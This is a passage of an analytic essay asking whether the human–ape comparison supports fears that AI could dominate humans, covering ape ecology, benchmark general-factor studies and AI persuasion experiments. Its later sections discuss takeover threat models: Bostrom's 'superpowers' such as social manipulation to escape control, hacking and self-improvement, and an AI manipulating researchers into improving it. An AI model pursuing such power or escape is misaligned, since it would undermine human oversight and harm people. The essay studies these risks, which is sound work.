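These figures are rough. Surveyors usually count the nests that apes build each night, which leaves out infants, and nobody has a reliable total for bonobos. The western lowland gorilla figure is a projection for 2020 from earlier surveys.

Dominance is better measured by which species controls the habitat and decides whether others survive than by numbers alone. Chickens outnumber people about three to one, but people decide how nearly all of them live and die.

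CITES reports that mining overlaps about a fifth of African ape habitat, and that the overlap is 65 per cent in Guinea, which has the largest remaining population of western chimpanzees. An index of roads, cropland, buildings and human population strongly predicts how many apes live in a place. Hadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sumatra, where forest structure and human population density best predicted orangutan density. Sumatran orangutans declined by 19.5 per cent in about a decade. Forest loss explained 76 per cent of the variation in population change between areas. Some areas lost more orangutans than forest loss predicted, probably because people killed them.

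Human decisions can also reverse a decline. Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species. Mountain gorillas, which people have protected intensively for decades, rose from 620 to more than 1,000, according to *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz, 2026). Grauer's gorillas fell by roughly 60 per cent in about 20 years, according to Senckenberg, a German natural history institute. The difference lies mostly in what people did around them, not in the gorillas' intelligence.

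Some of the human decisions that affect apes take the form of lending rules and government policy. In 2018 the World Bank's lending arm for private companies began requiring borrowers with projects in ape habitat to consult a group of ape specialists, according to CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2025). Indonesia's forestry ministry co-authored the new orangutan count and says it will use the findings to guide policy, according to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026).

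Humans dominate apes in the sense that what humans do largely determines what happens to apes, whether or not anyone intends the result. Every country with wild great apes forbids killing them, yet poaching continues, and much of the damage is a side effect of people wanting gold, timber or farmland. Some threats are hardly under anyone's control. Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026) estimate that landslides after extreme rain in 2025 killed about 11 per cent of the main population of Tapanuli orangutans.

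### How much weaker humans are

The best-known human deficit is strength, although popular accounts exaggerate it. Experiments in the 1920s suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men of the same weight, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* questions this result because the methods were poor and later work did not replicate it. In 2017 Matthew O'Neill and colleagues estimated that chimpanzee muscle produces about 1.35 times as much dynamic force and power as human muscle of the same size. *Exploring the effects of skeletal architecture and muscle properties on bipedal standing* uses the same figure for force.

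Apes' advantage in muscle power seems to come from their mixture of muscle fibres. Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025), in *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, compared 49 fibres from one bonobo with 85 from young men. Fibres of the same type produced similar power for their volume, though one bonobo is a small sample. Fast fibres produce about four times as much power as slow ones, so a muscle with a larger share of them is more powerful. In a hypothetical case where fast fibres made up 60 per cent of an ape's muscle and 40 per cent of a person's, the ape's would produce 2.8 units of power (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) and the person's 2.2, a difference of 27 per cent.

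Humans and other primates may differ more in whole-body strength than in the strength of their muscles alone. In *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes*, 42 people, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled a handle to raise a weight, and the animals were almost twice as strong as the people. Untrained captive animals beat university basketball players and professional climbers. But a commentary, *Jocks versus Geeks*, points out that the apparatus may have given the animals better leverage, and that they may have tried harder because they were pulling for food.

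Speed, smell and hearing make a more mixed list.

| Measure | Humans | Chimpanzees | Another animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 44 km/h (Usain Bolt) | about 40 km/h | cheetah, over 90 km/h |
| Working genes for smell receptors | about 400 | about 380 | African elephant, about 1,950 |
| Highest audible frequency | about 20 kHz | nearly 30 kHz | dog, about 45 kHz |

The chimpanzee's speed is a popular estimate, but if it is right, a chimpanzee could easily outrun most people. Gene counts measure the sense of smell only indirectly, but they give no reason to think that humans have a much weaker sense of smell than chimpanzees. Most of the animals that far outperform humans in this table are not apes.

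### What human bodies do better

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) says that humans are not the fastest, toughest or most enduring creatures, and credits human achievement largely to shared knowledge and written language. The physical comparison is fair for the animal kingdom as a whole, but humans have some large physical advantages over other apes.

One is throwing. Neil Roach and colleagues reported in 2013 that an adult male chimpanzee throws at about 30 km/h, roughly a third of the speed of a good twelve-year-old baseball pitcher. The energy of a moving stone is

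E = ½mv²,

where m is its mass and v its speed, so the child's stone hits with about nine times the energy. The chimpanzee has stronger muscles, but the human shoulder can store energy as the arm goes back and release it suddenly.

Humans also have more endurance than other apes. The slow muscle fibres that make people weak also tire less easily, and sweating keeps the body cool. Chimpanzees usually travel a few kilometres a day, while hunter-gatherers often cover more than ten. However, in an annual race in Wales between runners and horses with riders, a horse wins in most years.

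The third advantage is control of the hands. De Diego, Casado and colleagues note in *Elbow Extensor Muscles in Humans and Chimpanzees* (2022) that people use their arms mainly for handling things, while chimpanzees also walk and climb with theirs. A human thumb is long enough to press firmly against the fingertips, which helps with making a blade or threading a needle. The anatomist Alan Walker suggested that the human nervous system holds back part of each muscle, which reduces strength but allows finer control. Degens and colleagues reply that people can already use at least 90 per cent of a muscle, so using all of it would add at most 11 per cent to their strength. That is too little to explain why apes are stronger, though people could have finer control for other reasons.

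These advantages complicate the claim that cleverer brains explain human dominance. A dolphin with a human mind could not light a fire or throw a spear. But good hands and shoulders were not enough either. Fossils suggest that human ancestors could throw well almost two million years ago, long before humans controlled the fate of gorillas.

### How a weakness stops mattering

A weakness can stop mattering if a tool does the job instead, a group pools its efforts, or the contest changes to one that doesn't require the missing ability. A spear can make all three possible for a hunter who is weaker than the prey.

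Suppose the hunter pushes with a force of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Spread over a fist with an area of 2,500 square millimetres, that force produces a pressure of 0.2 newtons per square millimetre. On a spear tip of 5 square millimetres, it produces 100 newtons per square millimetre, five hundred times as much. An animal may be twice as strong as the hunter, but the spear increases the pressure by far more than a factor of two.

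If each hunter has a one-in-four chance of stopping a charging animal, five hunters acting independently have a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.75⁵). Hunters who coordinate might do better, because the animal can face only one of them at a time.

A hunter who throws a spear from ten metres away stays out of reach of the animal's teeth and hands, so its strength counts for much less. Modern contests between humans and apes are much further removed from physical combat. When a government decides whether to permit a mine in a forest, the strength of the chimpanzees living there has no effect on the decision.

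Tools leave the human body as weak as before, and a spear's user must still be strong enough to lift it and dexterous enough to aim it. Tools alone are also not enough for dominance. Chimpanzees at Fongoli in Senegal sharpen sticks with their teeth and jab them into tree holes to catch bushbabies, but they do not throw these weapons and have not gone on to develop a range of others. Humans had a culture that kept and improved the spear.

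### Four ways of combining abilities

Whether a lead in one ability can outweigh several weaknesses depends on how abilities combine into power. Suppose a human scores 2 for strength, 5 for senses and 9 for shared knowledge (what an individual can draw on from its group), while an ape scores 6, 6 and 3. The last column shows how high the human's knowledge score must be to beat the ape if nothing else changes.

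| Rule | Power equals | Human | Ape | Knowledge the human needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of the scores | 16 | 15 | More than 8 |
| Multiplication | The product of the scores | 90 | 108 | More than 10.8 |
| Weakest link | The lowest score | 2 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| Substitution | The highest score | 9 | 6 | More than 6 |

If power is the sum of a creature's abilities, a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another, point for point. Multiplying the scores suits abilities that make one another more useful, as good aim makes a good spear more useful, but a zero on any of them leaves no power at all. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest score sets the total, which fits cases where every ability is essential. Under substitution, the highest score sets it, because the best ability can do the work of all the others.

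A large enough lead in one ability decides the outcome under every rule except the weakest link. If the human's knowledge score rises from 9 to 90, the human wins easily under addition, multiplication and substitution, but the weakest-link rule still limits the human's score to 2. Shared knowledge can grow tenfold like this in a few centuries, unlike strength or hearing.

No single rule for combining abilities fits the whole human case. Human dominance counts against a weakest-link rule that treats strength as essential, but some abilities, such as handling objects, may well be essential. Multiplying abilities fits human history better than adding them. If early humans had capable brains and hands but little accumulated knowledge, the product would have been small, and it would have grown with knowledge even though brains stayed the same.

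Substitution also seems to work mostly in one direction. Knowledge can replace strength by providing a spear or a bulldozer, but a gorilla cannot use its muscles to replace knowledge. If tools raise the human's effective strength from 2 to 9, the human's lowest score becomes 5 while the ape's is still 3, so the human wins even by the weakest-link rule.

Like rankings by a weighted index, these results depend on the units. If the tester doubles everyone's strength score, the human has 4 and the ape 12. The ape now wins by addition, 21 to 18, and by substitution, 12 to 9, while the human wins by the weakest link, 4 to 3. Only multiplication gives the same winner as before, because doubling both strength scores doubles both products. Even with a rule for combining them, test scores therefore cannot show who would have power over whom unless they measure what each ability accomplishes in the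 contest.

### Why chimpanzees do not rule the forest

The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that "smarter animal wins" is the wrong lesson to draw from humans and chimpanzees. According to the essay, chimpanzees do not dominate the animals they outperform on tests. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, sometimes die in encounters with them, and do not reshape the landscape to suit themselves. The essay finds no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls the rest.

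Chimpanzees do have some power over other species. At Ngogo in Uganda, red colobus monkeys declined by almost 90 per cent between 1975 and 2007, and researchers think chimpanzee hunting was the main cause. In Gabon in 2019, groups of chimpanzees attacked gorillas twice and killed an infant each time. But predators not known for intelligence can also devastate their prey, and chimpanzees could not have decided to protect the colobus once the monkeys became scarce. The objection still holds for leopards, which are a clearer test than monkeys.

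A commenter on the essay suggested why clever animals might not try to control their rivals. In the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals compete for the same food. A "hawk" fights and a "dove" backs down. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. Two hawks then average (2 − 10)/2 = −4 each, and two doves average 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. If one animal is certain to fight, the other does better to back down and get 0 than to fight and average −4, however clever it is.

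Weapons change this calculation. If armour and a long spear reduce the harm one side suffers when injured from 10 to 1, and it still wins half its fights, it averages 0.5 against an opponent that fights and 2 against one that retreats. Backing down would bring it 0 and 1 respectively, so it should now fight whatever the other does. People and gorillas are even more unevenly matched, because a gorilla cannot threaten most of the people whose decisions affect it.

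The usual answer to the objection is that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold. Commenters on the essay variously place it at accumulating knowledge over generations, making better weapons than other animals have, or building shelters and storing food. On this view, chimpanzees gain little power from outranking leopards because both are below the threshold. A threshold would also explain why early humans, who presumably outranked chimpanzees, had no great power over them for most of their history.

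A threshold preserves the link between intelligence and power but weakens it, because below the threshold a higher rank in intelligence does not predict more control. Each suggested threshold also concerns a particular achievement, which a species might reach through its hands or social life as well as through general intelligence. Humans are the only living species to have crossed these thresholds, so it is impossible to tell by comparison with another species which one was decisive, or whether there is another further up.

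## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

The fourth step of the gorilla argument is that an AI could have more intelligence than humans do. As with animals, this raises the question of whether the separate abilities of AI systems depend on one quantity. Researchers have much more data on AI systems than on animals, because developers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and more consistently than people do across mental tests. But most of these comparisons leave out people, and the same models are still far better at some human jobs than at others.

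### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In the simplest case, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

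score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The researchers look for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 4. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88 per cent on the first and 12 per cent on the second. Very unequal scores are therefore compatible with a single scale, because one test may be harder. It is better evidence against a single scale if one model scores higher on the first benchmark and another scores higher on the second, because no pair of capabilities can fit both results exactly.

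The index ranks AI models but does not measure how much intelligence each has. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the assumptions in the statistical model, so using the index as the quantity I in Bostrom's growth equation requires a further argument.

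### How much one factor explains

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analysed the scores behind its index using principal component analysis, the method that yields g from people's test scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it.

Other researchers have found larger shares with fewer benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and counted a model separately at each reasoning-effort setting. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used published scores for major language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers a larger group, and David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in 2024.

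| Study | Systems | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

Using few tests inflates the share of variance that the first component explains, as it did for the babblers, but not by enough to explain the shares found for AI systems. With twelve unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 8 per cent of the variance, and in random data the size of Zhu's it rarely explained more than 15 per cent. The shares for AI systems are also well above the 40 per cent or so typical of human g. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because it used a wider range of tests, including understanding videos and playing games.

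Besides the main factor, Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are relatively good at operating a computer and doing office work, and relatively weak at video and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the pattern lasted, though the two 2026 models it names had almost closed the gap in mathematics.

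Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie the abilities of AI systems. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one team found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found only one, partly because their tests did not cover enough abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70 per cent of the variance and up to two more that exceed what random data would produce.

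Zhu tested whether extra factors help predict scores on four benchmarks of paid or practical work, holding back one benchmark at a time. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 openly available models. The structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-back answers with the smallest average error. This structure resembles the one Deaner and colleagues used for primates. *AI Cartography* also found that the gains from making models larger were uneven, and that progress on one benchmark could go with worse performance on another.

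### Shared dates, data and designs

Part of the common factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations, just as a sample of children aged two to four did. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. After a similar correction by Zhu, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to be sure of any real fall. A large factor remains after these corrections, which probably understate it because they also remove real progress.

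Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most of the correlations became negative after the first component was removed, but the method tends to produce this result. The five benchmarks counted almost equally towards the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five sets of scores that add up to zero correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

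The models are also related to one another. Krakauer warns that they are not independent draws from a population, because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and their developers aim at the same benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models. Testing 4,000 of them therefore gives fewer than 4,000 independent results.

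These leaderboards also leave out programs built for one purpose. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. If researchers added many such programs, the correlations would be much weaker. The common factor therefore describes today's language models and may not hold for AI systems with other designs.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did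 not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer had trained for. Outsiders can't easily find such a task, because they don't know what the models saw in training. The answer matters for Bostrom's account of rapid self-improvement, because if abilities rise together only because developers train for each of them, an AI would have to work on each of its abilities separately.

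### Uneven results in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that half of the projects took professionals more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Part of that rise may have come from a new procedure in which a second agent criticised the work before delivery. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

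In the same table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. The gap between 89.3 and 41.3 does not by itself show an uneven profile, because the freelance projects may be harder. A comparison with people is more informative, because professionals had completed every one of these projects, while the best AI system in the table failed on more than half.

Meanwhile, AI was solving problems that no person had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in every dimension. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that autumn, succeeded on only about 21 per cent of the freelance projects.

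If people and AI systems find the same tasks hard, projects that take people longer should also be harder for AI. They are in some areas, including programming, but 新智元 reports that they are not in the Remote Labor Index. This pattern fits what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

Performance is uneven even within one line of work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that agents used in its own research had completed 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

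Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
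| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 60% of the time and declines to answer the rest. Yet it ranked second on the firm's overall Intelligence Index. This guessing rate doesn't purely measure ability, because a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible result. But it is useful for a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, and a high overall rank evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

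### One factor and a widening gap

Abilities can share a strong common factor and still have an uneven profile, because a correlation shows only whether scores rise together, not how high they are or how fast each one rises. The table gives invented marks out of 100 for three successive AI models and one person.

| Test-taker | Proving theorems | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 5 |
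| Second model | 50 | 15 |
| Third model | 80 | 25 |
| Person | 40 | 90 |

Across the three models, the correlation between the two scores is 1, and a single factor explains all of the variance. Each new model scores 30 marks higher than the last on theorems and 10 marks higher on projects, so the gap between the two scores grows from 15 marks for the first model to 55 for the third. The third model gets twice the person's mark on theorems but little more than a quarter of the person's mark on projects, so neither is better at both.

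Adding the person to the analysis lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.01. The first component then explains 51 per cent of the variance, about what it would explain for two unrelated tests. The studies of language models left people out, as did the studies of G in primates. The common factor found in language models therefore supports ranking AI models against one another, but not against humans.

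The factor does matter for how later models will compare with people. If the models in the example kept gaining 10 marks on projects, the tenth would overtake the person on projects, as the second had already done on theorems. AI could thus go from being better than people at some tasks to being better at all of them, but it would pass them at very different times on different tasks.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

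Two leading AI researchers disagree about whether even humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He had already called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a talk in Paris that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. LeCun argues that people think their intelligence is general only because they don't notice the problems they can't handle. One of his examples is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

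Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but thinks brains and AI models are general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Such a system could in principle learn anything computable if it also had enough data. On chess, he was more impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

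LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. For example, 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. To store an arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to each set, a mind would need one bit of memory per set, far more than any brain or computer has.

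That calculation shows that no finite mind is universal. Hassabis already grants this about humans, and it does not show that humans are narrower than apes or machines. Hassabis's standard cannot be used to rank minds either, because very different systems can meet it. An ordinary computer with enough memory meets it, and so would a system that took a million years to learn what another learned in an hour.

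Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI developers should aim for adaptability instead of generality. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and could also do useful things that humans cannot. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because a system that spreads its resources over many tasks has less for each. Like Kelly's argument about trade-offs, this argument holds only for systems with equal resources.

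The two men also disagree about how to build such systems. In January 2026, LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, while Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years (Fortune, 2026). LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the physical world, partly from video.

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. That is easier to test than an ability to learn anything at all, but it leaves open whether systems can be ranked on a single scale. A system might learn new mathematics in an hour and still need months to learn an animator's job, so researchers would have to find out whether systems that learn one kind of task faster also learn others faster.

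## Whether superiority in a few abilities would be enough

If an AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the gorilla argument can't rely on the AI being more intelligent overall. Without a single scale of intelligence, the argument needs three premises.

1. Some set of abilities is enough for dominance when one side is far ahead in all of them.
2. An AI could be far ahead of humans in such a set.
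3. Its weaknesses in other abilities would not cancel the advantage.

If all three are true, an AI could dominate humans. Whether it would try is a separate question about its goals.

Bostrom already comes close to this version in the publisher's description of *Superintelligence*, which attributes human dominance to "distinctive capabilities" that other animals' brains lack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar position in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no, and accept that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water", so an AI could have limitations of its own and be just as far ahead of us. The logic is sound, because one mind can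 be far ahead of another even if no scale ranks all minds. However, they show only that such a gap is possible, not that an AI would lead in the abilities that bring power.

They are responding to critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom's case for rapid progress depends on treating intelligence as one quantity, and that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than they did in becoming human, yet the earlier growth gave no animal power like ours. Bostrom expects an AI to be to us what we are to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant beside a mouse, with a vastly larger brain but no control over the mouse's life.

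The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replies in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, such as that intelligence could bring omnipotence. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the question about the elephant. The restated argument can answer it, because an elephant is not much better than a mouse at making tools, doing research or organising others. But this answer works only if someone says which abilities matter before seeing who wins.

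### Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists

Bostrom lists six "superpowers", abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a similar list. He says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. The table matches Carlsmith's examples with Bostrom's six superpowers. The uses it gives for the superpowers come from *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter.

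| Bostrom's ability | What an AI could use it for | Carlsmith's nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Research and engineering |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Taking computers and money | Hacking |
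| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance | Research and engineering |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest | Business strategy |

Carlsmith and Bostrom list nearly the same abilities, but their standards are very different. Carlsmith compares the AI with the best humans, while Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was a better hacker than any person would meet Carlsmith's standard but could still lose to thousands of defenders with their own AI tools.

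Bostrom's standard makes it more plausible that a few abilities would be enough for dominance, while Carlsmith's makes it more plausible that an AI could have them. The argument fails if its premises use different standards. Carlsmith avoids this mistake because he does not treat advanced capability as sufficient. His argument also requires that the system make plans in pursuit of goals and understand what it could gain from power.

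Bostrom thinks an AI might need very few superior abilities at first, because one ability can produce others. For example, an AI excellent at AI research could build itself better social skills. One reader in the discussion *superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers* added that other abilities can do this too, since an AI excellent at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it.

He also argues that a few narrow strengths could be enough for an agent to spread through much of the reachable universe, and that humanity's present abilities are already enough. But the agent he describes is patient and careful, and has no opponents. His argument therefore can't show that such strengths would let one party dominate another, because that depends on both parties.

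### What one example can justify

Comparing humans with apes gives little help in choosing the list. Suppose humans lead apes in six respects: general capacity, language, shared goals, control of the hands, throwing and accumulated knowledge. Human dominance shows that all six together are enough. But any of the 2⁶ − 1 = 63 sets of one or more of these might have been enough on its own.

If early humans already had the first five advantages and still did not control the fate of gorillas, no set of those five is enough. That rules out 31 of the 63 sets, and the other 32 all include accumulated knowledge.

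Accumulated knowledge is on neither Bostrom's list nor Carlsmith's. A commenter on the reading group's summary made a similar point, saying that the discussion had mostly treated individual mental skills as the important thing. If humans became powerful by getting better at passing on culture, the commenter argued, we should ask how powerful an AI would be with more bandwidth and better ways to store and retrieve information.

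Persuasion and hacking are on the lists because they bring power over people. They also play no part in human dominance over gorillas, so the evidence for them comes from companies, armies and political campaigns. This evidence is much better than a comparison of one pair of species, because it covers thousands of cases, including failures. But the winners were all people, who had bodies, legal rights and allies, so an AI with the same skills might gain less from them.

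### Vinding's step from zero to one

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that AI can't repeat the human lead over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language or cumulative technology, while modern humans have a great deal of both. An AI could predict the planets' movements slightly better than we do, but it could not be the first to have a science of physics.

He adds that people already understand a great deal about any mind, however powerful, because physics, economics and game theory would apply to it too. A chimpanzee has no comparable understanding of human politics. Like Henrich, he attributes human power more to networks of people than to individual brains, so he does not expect a better "brain" in one machine to have a similar effect by itself.

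He uses chess to argue that humans are not near the bottom of the scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner has a rating of about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, while one estimate puts the best possible player at about 3,600. By that estimate, Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

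But the smaller gap is still enough to win nearly every point. With a difference of 718 points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) = 0.016,

or fewer than two points from a hundred games. Carlsen also understands chess very well, so understanding an opponent's methods in general terms does not stop it from winning.

The best reply to Vinding is that one group can dominate another without having an ability the other lacks entirely. When British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803, both they and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had language and cumulative culture, and there is no reason to think that either had better brains. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had killed most of the Tasmanians, and the colonial government had moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. The colonists' advantages in population, weapons and overseas supplies were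 differences of degree.

An AI's advantage could also be one of degree. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, discussing a similar argument, point out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in minutes. One copy's discoveries could reach all the others at once. To take invented figures, if human knowledge grew by 3 per cent a year and an AI's grew by 30 per cent from the same starting level, the AI would have about ten times as much after ten years.

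This reply assumes that the AI keeps its discoveries to itself. If people can use what it learns, their knowledge grows too, and the gap need not open. There may also be a further threshold above the one humans crossed. Vinding's argument shows only that this threshold can't be language or cumulative technology.

### Persuasion, when the conversation happens

AI systems have already beaten human experts at persuasion, one of the listed abilities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved it by about 13 points.

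| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly.

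In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, even though their firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Without those limits, it answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. At the debaters' pace, a single AI reply of its usual length would have taken nearly nine minutes. Speed can decide the result of a conversation because the other person won't wait that long. This is a reason to doubt another of Davis's objections, that running a machine ten times as fast only saves time because the slower machine will get there eventually.

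The experiments measured persuasion by text between strangers, and canvassers and debaters might do better in person. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on donations.

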